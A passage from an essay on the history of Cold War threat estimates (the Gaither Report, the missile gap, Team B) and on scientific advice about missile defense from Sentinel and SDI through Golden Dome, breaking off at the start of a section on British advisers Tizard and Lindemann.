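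The Gaither Report proposed spending $44.2 billion over five years on top of a defense budget of $38 billion a year. In the peak year, 1961, the extra cost would be $11.9 billion, an increase of 31 percent. The first $19.1 billion would go mainly to bombers and missiles. The Air Force would keep perhaps 500 bombers ready to take off before an attack arrived, and the planned first force of ICBMs would grow from 80 to 600. The other $25.1 billion, which had lower priority, would pay for air and missile defenses and for nationwide fallout shelters, which the panel had originally been asked about.

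The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that Eisenhower thanked the panel for a "marvelous piece of work" but asked how much of the national product Americans would agree to give up, and whether the program would require economic controls. John Foster Dulles objected that the United States could "write off" its European allies if it built shelters they could not afford. Eisenhower remarked that a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole program regardless of its effect on the people. He then sent the recommendations to the departments for comment, as he had with Killian's report, and approved only modest spending increases.

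At the end of the meeting Eisenhower said it would be interesting to test how long the subject stayed secret. It lasted about six weeks, until Chalmers Roberts described the report in The Washington Post on 20 December. When the National Security Council considered releasing the report, Vice President Nixon said that most of the recommendations were already in Roberts's story, and that the real concern was the timetable of Soviet strength. Eisenhower refused to release it, so for fifteen years the public knew the panel's alarming conclusions but could not check its reasoning. The government declassified the report in January 1973, on an appeal from The New York Times.

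The panel was right that American bombers were vulnerable. Sprague told Eisenhower privately that on a recent day very few could have taken off within the likely warning time, and the Air Force put more of them on alert. They were vulnerable even to an attack by Soviet bombers alone. The panel's date for the Soviet missile threat was wrong by several years.

### The missile gap

The official forecasts came from National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA and the other intelligence agencies tried to agree on a judgment and recorded their dissents in footnotes. These estimates had already been wrong about Soviet bombers. At an air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts inferred that about twice as many must exist. They also assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, worked two shifts and would soon be joined by a second plant.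 By 1956 the agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

CIA economists then studied the numbers on the aircraft's tails. They found numbers ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9, and concluded that the planes came in batches of five. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA material on the missile gap. He argues that the Air Force gave up its estimate of 500 Soviet bombers only to replace it with an estimate of 500 Soviet ICBMs. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a set of papers by Howard Stoertz, does not mention such a swap, but it lists the shrinking bomber program among the reasons analysts expected many missiles.

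The table shows how the forecasts changed. It combines figures from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and Stoertz. The 1957 figure is for missiles the Soviet Union could have by mid-1960 to mid-1961, and the later figures are for launchers. The main September 1961 figure in the first column is for that month.

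| Date of estimate | Main figure, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Main figure, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

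The Army and Navy came closest. In August 1960 they expected 50 launchers by the middle of 1961, and in June 1961 they wrote "a few". Like the Air Force, they had a budgetary interest in the estimate, because a big Soviet missile force would justify a big American one, and the Air Force would get most of the money. British analysts, who had very similar evidence, also forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately than the Americans did, but their forecasts of shorter-range missiles were poor. The different results probably came from different assumptions.

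American analysts had good evidence that the first Soviet ICBM worked, because they could track its test flights, but almost no evidence of how many the Soviet Union was building. In February 1960 they based the low end of their forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two.

The CIA regularly consulted a panel of missile experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, with members from the armed services and other contractors. In November 1958 the experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July, but when they met again in August 1959 there had been only 15. They concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, though they still thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

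Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, drew a different conclusion from the same shortage of tests. In 1958 he complained that CIA analysts were hiding Soviet tests from Allen Dulles. The CIA had counted only six, and Lanphier knew from Convair's experience that engineers needed about twenty before a missile was ready. He correctly inferred that either the count or the forecast was wrong, but he blamed the count when the error was in the forecast. He took his complaint to Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president, and Symington pressed the case against Eisenhower.

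In early 1960 intelligence officers reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a force of the forecast size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left many signs. Air Force officers replied that the searchers were missing the evidence, which was possible because the U-2 had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Stoertz later wrote that the estimators had decided that a lack of firm evidence did not mean there was no deployment. That reasoning was correct, but they then forecast more than a hundred launchers that nobody had seen.

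By September 1961 CORONA, the satellite that Land and Killian had promoted, had given the agencies good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found only five confirmed or possible launch complexes, some of them unfinished. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Hyland panel, which now included Kistiakowsky, concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first ones were huge and used a fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long.

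The correction came after the 1960 election, in which John Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. The gap was actually in America's favor. The error did not extend to medium-range missiles. The September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for them, most aimed at Europe.

### The origins of Team B

According to *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a CIA history of the estimates, forecasts in the 1960s tended instead to be too low because analysts did not realize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the American missile force. By the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers and the United States had 1,054. Albert Wohlstetter, formerly of RAND, drew attention to the low forecasts in a series of articles beginning in 1974.

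The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens who reviewed intelligence for the White House, took up the complaint. Its members included Edward Teller and John Foster, the former Pentagon research director. In 1975 the board proposed that outsiders write a rival estimate from the same secret evidence. William Colby, the CIA director, refused. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. The government's analysts became Team A and the outsiders Team B.

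Team B had three panels. One studied Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft, and another studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs. The third, on Soviet objectives, became the best known and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) also lists Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency. Pipes hoped to recruit Nitze, who joined as an adviser nineteen years after the Gaither Report.

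In their report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), Team B's members acknowledged that officials had favored people with a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. The purpose was to test the official view against its strongest critics, but nobody appointed a similar team of experts who thought the official view too pessimistic.

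Pipes and his colleagues argued that American analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They preferred to interpret the weapons in light of Russian history, Communist doctrine and Soviet military writing. This had some advantages, because a photograph of a missile does not show its intended use. But once they had decided that Soviet intentions were aggressive, they could interpret almost any weapon, or even the absence of one, as consistent with that view.

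### Team B's claims and the later evidence

Team B predicted that the Soviet Union might have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was about 235, and it reached nearly 500 only by the early 1990s. Team B also treated the Backfire as a bomber that could attack the United States, while some CIA analysts thought it was mainly for use in Europe and Asia and at sea. In 1985 the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which had long taken the more alarming view, reduced its estimate of the aircraft's range.

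The accuracy panel argued that the agencies were underrating Soviet missile guidance. Accuracy mattered because a warhead must land very close to a concrete silo to destroy the missile inside. The agencies moved toward the panel's position, and for several years American politicians warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American ICBMs. In 1985 the CIA concluded that it had overestimated the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, by about a third. Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War indicate that the missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate for such a strike. Soviet engineers did greatly improve accuracy in the 1980s, but this was later than the panel had expected.

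Team B's weakest argument concerned submarines. American missile submarines were so quiet that listening for them was nearly hopeless, and Soviet scientists were looking for other ways to detect them. The objectives panel found no sign that the Soviet navy had put such a system into service. The panel thought this was hard to explain after so much research, and suggested that the Soviets might already be using one without American knowledge. The obvious explanation was that the research had not succeeded. The Soviet navy did fit some attack submarines with instruments for sensing another submarine's wake, which gives Team B a little support. But there is still no public evidence that the navy could reliably find American missile submarines in the open ocean.

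Team B's broadest claim was that Soviet leaders wanted superiority rather than parity and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Some officials agreed. Records in the State Department's documentary series describe one view that Moscow considered decisive superiority "practical and attainable", and another that the question was "much more open" in Soviet thinking. Later evidence partly supports Team B. Former Soviet officers confirmed in interviews after the Cold War that they had planned and trained to fight with nuclear weapons. But Soviet political leaders dreaded nuclear war, and in 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976. A government determined to gain superiority would probably have kept increasing that spending.

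### The defense of Team B and the reviews

Team B's defenders usually emphasize its method more than its particular forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) introduces extracts from the report and praises it for criticizing rivalry between agencies and the habit of judging each Soviet weapon in isolation. In *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, Pipes presented it as a step in the American government's move away from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that both sides are safest when neither can survive a nuclear war. In the CIA's *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, the team also suggested to the Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board ways to improve the methods and organization behind the estimates.

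The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* accepted part of this case. The senators thought that review by outside experts was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But they found the work less valuable than it could have been because the panel on objectives represented "only one segment" of opinion. They did not try to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union. In *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an assessment drafted in February 1977, a CIA staff member asked whether colleagues should revere Team B's report, discard it, or treat it as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

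The low forecasts of the 1960s are the best argument for holding the Team B exercise, but they are weak evidence that the 1976 estimates were also low. In 1989 CIA reviewers examined forecasts of Soviet long-range nuclear forces made between 1974 and 1986 and found that they had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize those forces. Team B was therefore pushing the agencies to raise estimates that were already too high. The overestimates had begun two years earlier, so Team B did not cause them, but it made them harder to notice.

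### Why the estimates ran high

The choice of panel members mattered most when there was little evidence. The Hyland panel consisted largely of people who built missiles, but it helped reduce the estimates in 1959 and again in 1961 because it had test counts and photographs. Pipes's panel was trying to judge the intentions of Soviet leaders and had no comparable evidence against which to test its members' existing beliefs.

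Cautious analysts could also produce an extreme forecast by making one pessimistic assumption after another. The bomber estimate depended on at least four, about the batches, the shifts, the second factory and the number of planes missing from the air show. If each had an independent one in four chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 1 in 256. But they were not independent, because a Soviet government that badly wanted 500 bombers would probably have made them all true. The forecast therefore depended mostly on a belief about Soviet intentions, although it looked like a calculation of factory output.

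Analysts also had more to fear from guessing low, because an underestimate could leave the country open to attack, while an overestimate wasted money, some of which went to the analyst's own service. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, wrote in a February 1961 note that the evidence on numbers of missiles was "fragmentary and equivocal" and that he would rather have given no numbers, but he felt he had to because the weapon was so important. Planning for a bad case can be sensible when a mistake could be fatal. But the official who decides how many missiles to buy should add the safety margin openly, because the country pays for it twice if the estimator has already added one.

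Overestimates of the Soviet threat did more than raise spending. The Kennedy administration went ahead with a force of 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs after the missile gap had disappeared, and the Soviet buildup of the 1960s was probably in part a response. Few people suffered for having been wrong. Nitze, for example, went from the Gaither panel to senior posts under Kennedy and Johnson, and then to Team B.

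Leaks favored the more alarming estimates because the people who leaked usually wanted more weapons, and officials could not answer them without revealing secrets. U-2 flights had shown Eisenhower no sign of a large Soviet missile force, but he would not say so publicly because that would expose the flights. The New York Times reported Team B's conclusions on 26 December 1976, less than a month before Jimmy Carter took office. Nitze, Pipes and others had just founded the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending, and several of Team B's members later joined the Reagan administration. *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* asks whether the outsiders contributed to the military buildup of the 1980s. They probably helped make the buildup respectable, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 did more to persuade the public. The government released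 the Team B reports only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

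## Testing missile defense against physics: from the ABM debate to Golden Dome

Claims about missile defense were easier to check than Team B's claims about what Soviet leaders wanted, which nobody outside the Kremlin could verify. A warhead coasting through space follows published laws of motion, even if its design is secret. A physicist without a clearance could not look up the power of an American radar, but could calculate how a balloon would move beside a warhead or how many satellites a defense in orbit would need.

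### Decoys, blackout and layers

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean ICBMs, divides a missile's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the burning engines make the missile easy to see, but an interceptor must start nearby or already be in orbit. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, it falls through the atmosphere for about a minute or less, so an interceptor can defend only a small area around its base.

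The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, but decoys also work well in it. Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so it looks like a decoy. The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes.

If the defender cannot tell decoys from warheads, it must fire an interceptor at every object. Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and nine good decoys. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for hitting warheads in midcourse. Even if every interceptor hit a different object, they would destroy an average of only 4.4 of the ten warheads. An attacker can saturate a defense this way with decoys, more warheads, or many missiles launched at once.

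Nuclear explosions can also black out radar. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would create a region more than 400 kilometers wide of electrically charged gas that absorbs radio waves. The signal loss, in decibels, falls with the square of the radar's frequency, so a 10-gigahertz radar would lose only 1/400 as much as a 0.5-gigahertz one. But the higher-frequency radar's signals would still fluctuate, making the warhead harder to pick out.

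Designers often propose several layers of defense, each attacking whatever the previous one missed. If three layers each stop 80 percent of warheads and fail independently, they let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Of 10,000 warheads, 80 would arrive. But the layers may not fail independently. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all three share a fatal flaw, such as an inability to recognize the enemy's decoys. If the flaw exists, all 10,000 warheads arrive, and that possibility raises the average number arriving from 80 to 1,072.

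Physics also affects the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker adds. If the ratio is five, an attacker who spends $1 billion on missiles forces the defender to spend $5 billion or accept more damage. In 1985 Paul Nitze, then an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed that the United States deploy a missile defense only if it could survive an attack and if expanding it would cost less than the additional missiles needed to overcome it.

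### The advisers lose the argument over Sentinel

Eisenhower and Kennedy took their science advisers' advice not to deploy the Army's Nike-Zeus system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whom the State Department describes as the main promoters of missile defense under Johnson, then pressed for an improved version called Nike-X. It had two nuclear-armed interceptors. Spartan would attack warheads in space, and the smaller, faster Sprint would attack them after they had entered the atmosphere and shed their light decoys.

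Some outside scientists saw value in missile defense. A Defense Science Board task force (1966) thought money for an ABM system "might buy substantially more deterrence" than major upgrades to American missiles beyond those already planned.

On 4 January 1967 McNamara, who opposed a large system, brought every past and present White House science adviser and Pentagon research director to meet Johnson. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists all seven, along with the Joint Chiefs. In their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel report that six argued against deployment, the exception being John Foster, then the Pentagon's research director. Johnson was unconvinced. Congress wanted a system, and Richard Nixon was preparing to use the issue against him in the 1968 election.

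On 18 September McNamara announced Sentinel, a light defense against Chinese missiles, in a speech that mostly argued against a heavy one. He named the seven scientists and said they unanimously opposed defending American cities against the Soviet Union. He didn't mention that six of them had also opposed the system he was announcing, and the public had no way to know this because they had given their advice in private.

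In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who also advised the government, published the technical case against Sentinel in Scientific American. Using only unclassified physics, they argued that China could use balloons, clouds of radar-reflecting wire and nuclear blackout against Sentinel. Other physicists could repeat their calculations, so readers did not have to rely on the two men's reputations. But the calculations did not show what China would do or how soon. China did not test an ICBM over its full range until 1980.

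### Safeguard and the Senate hearings

In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. He moved the sites away from suburbs, where residents had protested, and made protecting the silos of American Minuteman missiles the system's main task. This was easier than protecting cities, because one warhead can ruin a city, but a defense of silos succeeds if enough missiles survive to retaliate. Time's *The ABM* reports that Bethe, a critic of Sentinel, told senators that its components were "well designed" and accepted using Sprint to guard Minuteman. But Safeguard relied on a few large radars designed for the earlier system, and these were much easier to destroy than the silos.

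Senator Albert Gore's subcommittee held hearings at which former science advisers testified against Nixon's Safeguard plan. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard said he had talked to outside scientists, but could name only Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that the two had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the decision unwise. According to *Advice and Dissent*, the Pentagon consulted PSAC only three days after Nixon had announced Safeguard. Almost all of PSAC's members opposed it, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential, making an exception only for one member who was willing to support a limited version. The Senate approved Safeguard that August only because the vice president broke a tie.

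In 1970 Foster told the senators that a panel including opponents of Safeguard had found that the equipment would "do the job" the Defense Department wanted. Two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the panel had not endorsed the plan. Goldberger testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from every direction. The panel's report, which the Pentagon released in July, showed that the panel thought a more cost-effective defense of Minuteman was possible and had reached no consensus on defending cities against China. Foster had a fair point that scientists should separate their politics from their technical judgments, but he was relying on a confidential report that senators could not check until two panel members objected.

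### The dispute over Minuteman

The opponents made technical mistakes too. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had worked on missile defense at the Pentagon, told the Senate that about a quarter of the Minuteman force would survive an attack by the Soviet Union's large SS-9 missiles, even under pessimistic assumptions. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's bomber study, calculated about 5 percent. They disagreed about how much blast a silo could withstand, what warheads the SS-9 would carry, and whether Soviet commanders could replace missiles that failed.

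A simplified example shows how much an attacker gains by seeing which missiles fail and redirecting others. Suppose 500 missiles carry 1,500 warheads towards 1,000 silos, 80 percent of the warheads arrive, and each one that arrives has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo. If the attacker must assign all the warheads in advance, half the silos face two warheads and half face one, and about 180 silos survive. If the attacker can redirect missiles to replace those that fail, every silo receives at least one working warhead, and only about 80 survive.

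Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine how both sides had conducted the debate. Its committee largely upheld his criticisms and found that Rathjens and other opponents had used misleading or mistaken analysis. Rathjens and his colleagues declined to cooperate with such a narrow review, and five of the society's twelve council members also objected to the proceedings. The report filled the whole September 1971 issue of the society's journal, at more than 130 pages. The society later printed letters about it as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*.

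Wohlstetter's arithmetic was probably more accurate, but his result did not show that Safeguard would help. Goldberger told the senators that if the Soviet Union had enough accurate missiles to threaten Minuteman, Safeguard would be "irrelevant", because the attack would overwhelm it. The United States would also have kept its missile submarines. The professional reviewers could identify errors in a survival estimate, but they did not try to settle whether the country should buy the system.

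In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They later reduced this to one site each. The United States opened its site, part of the Safeguard program, in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. Decoys and multiple warheads had made a full defense look hopeless, which helped both governments accept the limits. Safeguard's supporters could reasonably argue that the program had also given American negotiators something to trade.

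### Reagan's speech and the X-ray laser

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He had met Edward Teller, and in February the Joint Chiefs had advised him to give defenses more attention, but no scientific panel had examined whether a defense that effective was possible. His science adviser, George Keyworth, learned of the plan less than a week before the speech. Reagan had already chosen the goal, so scientific panels could influence only how the government pursued it.

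That summer more than fifty scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, drew up a research plan for the Pentagon. They concluded that new technology justified a large program. The administration created the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and planned to spend about $26 billion on it over five years. The panel's assignment was to find the most promising way to build a shield, not to advise on whether to build one.

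SDI's designers especially wanted to hit missiles during the boost phase. Bethe, Garwin and two colleagues explained in Scientific American that after this phase a maneuvering platform, or "bus", releases a missile's warheads one at a time, along with balloons, chaff and other decoys. A weapon that destroyed the missile before then would destroy all the warheads and decoys at once.

Teller promoted a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to produce beams of X-rays. Late in 1983 he wrote to Keyworth that the work was ready to move from science to engineering. A year later he suggested to Nitze that a desk-sized device might be able to destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons work at the Livermore laboratory, thought these claims far too optimistic and drafted corrections. The laboratory's director refused to let him send them, and Woodruff resigned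 his post in October 1985. Scientists at Los Alamos had meanwhile found that instruments in some tests made the beam look brighter than it was.

Outside scientists could show that an X-ray laser could not hit a missile that finished burning low in the atmosphere, because air absorbs X-rays. They could not check claims about the laser's brightness, because the measurements came from secret underground nuclear tests. Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons program at Livermore, had access to those measurements, but he needed his director's permission to tell the White House about them.

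The outsiders also miscalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists first claimed that a defense would need 2,400 laser-armed satellites, then cut the number to about 300. The astronomer Robert Jastrow attacked the critics in Commentary (1984), describing their "large bag of relatively inexpensive tricks" for protecting a missile, such as spinning it so that a laser could not burn through one spot. Supporters of missile defense had a good argument about the satellites, and they could make it because the calculation was public.

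### Parnas and the software

SDI also needed software to track thousands of objects, choose targets and assign weapons within minutes. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the Navy, joined a panel on the problem that paid $1,000 a day. He resigned in June 1985 and published his reasons.

Parnas argued that programmers have to know what a program must do, but SDI's programmers would not know what decoys or tactics the Soviet Union would use. Testing could not make up for this. An engineer who tests a bridge under several loads can infer how it will behave under loads in between, but software can work in one case and fail in a nearly identical one. Nobody can test a large program under every condition, as Willis Ware's task force had warned in 1970. Such programs become reliable because people use them, find errors and correct them. SDI would get its first realistic use in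 a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could repair the program. Parnas concluded that the United States could never trust the system enough to give up its nuclear weapons.

The remaining panel members replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the work among many nearly independent battle stations. An error in one station would then not disable the rest, and engineers could test each station separately. Other supporters compared SDI to the telephone network, which was reliable although nobody could test every combination of calls. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's best-known operating system, also thought the software was possible.

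Parnas answered that the telephone network handled real calls every day and did not have to survive an enemy's surprise attack. Separate stations would help with random breakdowns, but if they ran the same program, they could all make the same mistake about a new decoy. He did not prove that the software would fail, and a Soviet planner could not have counted on it to fail. His argument was strongest against Reagan's original goal, because a country needs far more confidence in a defense to disarm and rely on it than to make an enemy hesitate.

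The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely agreed with Parnas in 1988. It warned of a significant probability that the system would suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time the United States used it in a real war. It also expected the first version of SDI to stop at most a modest fraction of Soviet warheads.

### The laser gaps and Brilliant Pebbles

In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of lasers and particle beams, the most ambitious part of SDI. The Pentagon gave the study group classified briefings and later spent months reviewing the text for secrets, so the study drew on more than public physics. The group compared the power that existing devices could produce with the power needed to destroy a missile. Chemical lasers fell short by a factor of at least 100, and excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet light, by a factor of about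 10,000. The group thought it would take at least ten more years of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work.

SDI's managers complained that the study was too pessimistic and pointed out that it did not cover the rockets they now planned to deploy first, which destroy their targets by colliding with them. The second objection was fair, but the managers had turned to these rockets partly because the lasers were so far from ready.

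One of these plans was Brilliant Pebbles, which would have put several thousand small interceptors in orbit to find targets on their own. Teller and his Livermore colleague Lowell Wood promoted it. JASON reviewed the idea in 1989 and found no fundamental technical obstacle, though it wanted more work on countermeasures. Its members had often criticized SDI, so this finding is some evidence that they judged each proposal separately. The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

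### The case for a partial defense

Many supporters never expected a perfect shield. Fred Hoffman, who had worked with Wohlstetter on the bomber study, led a second Pentagon panel in 1983. It argued that a limited defense could still deter an attack by making its results uncertain. Suppose a Soviet planner wants at least a 90 percent chance of destroying a command post, and each warhead that gets through has a 90 percent chance of doing so. One warhead is enough without a defense, but the planner needs four if a defense stops half of all warheads. Across hundreds of targets, an attacker might run out of warheads or decide that the attack was too risky.

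The argument is sound for military targets but depends on the cost-exchange ratio, because the attacker can respond by building more warheads. It is weaker for cities, which an attacker can destroy without hitting every target. A limited defense is more likely to work against a country with a few missiles or against an accidental launch. President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build one against North Korea and similar states. Trachtenberg (2025) writes in *Defending America* that later administrations mostly kept to this narrow aim.

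To meet Bush's 2004 deadline, the Pentagon exempted the system from its usual rule of testing weapons before buying them, and installed most of the interceptors before their designs had passed an intercept test. Official reviewers pointed to similar problems. A panel under General Larry Welch had warned in 1998 of a "rush to failure", and the Defense Science Board stressed in 2011 that the system depended on telling warheads from other objects. The American Physical Society judges that the Pentagon has addressed some of these problems but not solved them.

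### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China. It would include interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society had revised its study by February, using only public information. The study group, which included scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore, estimated how many orbiting interceptors would be needed to have one within reach of each North Korean missile during the boost phase.

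| North Korean attack | Interceptors if they fire at once | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel ICBM | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel ICBMs | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel ICBM | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel ICBMs | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are for a system in which every interceptor works and Alaska and some northern cities are left undefended. The numbers are large because satellites keep moving, so at any moment most are over the wrong part of the Earth.

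Simple arithmetic shows why solid-fuel missiles are harder to intercept than liquid-fuel ones. The interceptors accelerate at ten times the force of gravity to 4 kilometers per second, which takes about 40 seconds and covers about 80 kilometers. Against the liquid-fuel missile, the defense can fire 65 seconds after launch and must hit by 285 seconds, which gives an interceptor 220 seconds to travel about 800 kilometers (the study's figure is about 1,000). The solid-fuel missile burns out sooner, leaving only 120 seconds, enough for about 400 kilometers. Halving the reach cuts the area each interceptor can cover to a quarter, so the defense needs four times as many.

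The study put the initial cost of 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion. If North Korea added an eleventh missile, the United States would need about 550 more, costing $10 billion to $18 billion. The study assumed the missile would cost North Korea about $20 million. That gives a cost-exchange ratio of 500 to 900, which the members rounded to 1,000.

Technology may lower the ratio. SpaceX builds and launches its Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million per tonne. If the military could match that price, each interceptor and its housing, at about 0.6 tonnes, would cost $1.8 million, and the ratio would fall to about 50. If the North Korean missile, with its warhead and launcher, really cost $100 million, the ratio would still be 10.

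Supporters also point to better interceptors. In April 2024 Israel, the United States and their partners stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the Iranian ballistic missiles that had not already failed. The physicist David Wright says in Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* that interceptors can now "hit a bullet with a bullet" quite often under good conditions. But the Iranian missiles were slower than ICBMs, and Israel could tolerate a few hits because they carried conventional explosives. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues more broadly that defenses deter attacks and give leaders more time and options in a crisis.

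In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Trump had put the cost at $175 billion. CBO's version included 7,800 armed satellites to counter ten ICBMs at once. Each satellite would cost an average of $22 million and last only five years, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Before any replacements, that is about $17 billion per attacking missile, close to the top of the Physical Society's range. Even then, CBO wrote, the system would "not be an impenetrable shield" against Russia or China (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*).

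General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, replied that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", quoted in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He may be right that his design is cheaper, but its details are largely secret. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at a Washington research institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO did not know what Golden Dome would cost and had been honest about it. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has put the cost at between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on how many interceptors are in space.

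Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They also doubt more modest plans, because one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. Lamb and Grego also led the Physical Society's study and wrote the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, so these three assessments are less independent than they look. CBO's cost estimate is better corroboration because a different organization produced it.

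Opinions vary more on a smaller system. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an Air University article, concludes that Golden Dome might offer limited protection against states like North Korea but could make Russia and China less secure unless the United States showed restraint. Guetlein's office now plans to begin by defending against attacks by such states and strikes aimed at American leaders. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not produce the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable, according to The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome*. Without them, the defense would depend mostly on hitting warheads in midcourse, where decoys work best.

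## British defense advice from Tizard and Lindemann to Zuckerman

American presidents could consult several scientists about missile defense, even if they then ignored the advice. In wartime Britain, Winston Churchill relied mainly on one scientist, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann. Before the war, the Air Ministry had taken advice from a committee under Henry Tizard, a chemist who headed Imperial College in London. The two men's quarrel later became a well-known example of the risk of relying on a single scientific adviser.

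### Tizard's committee and radar

Late in 1934 the Air Ministry created the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence to look for better ways of stopping bombers. Hansard (1935), the record of Parliament's debates, names the committee's outside members as Tizard, the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett. The ministry's research director, H. E. Wimperis, was also a member, and his colleague A. P. Rowe was secretary.

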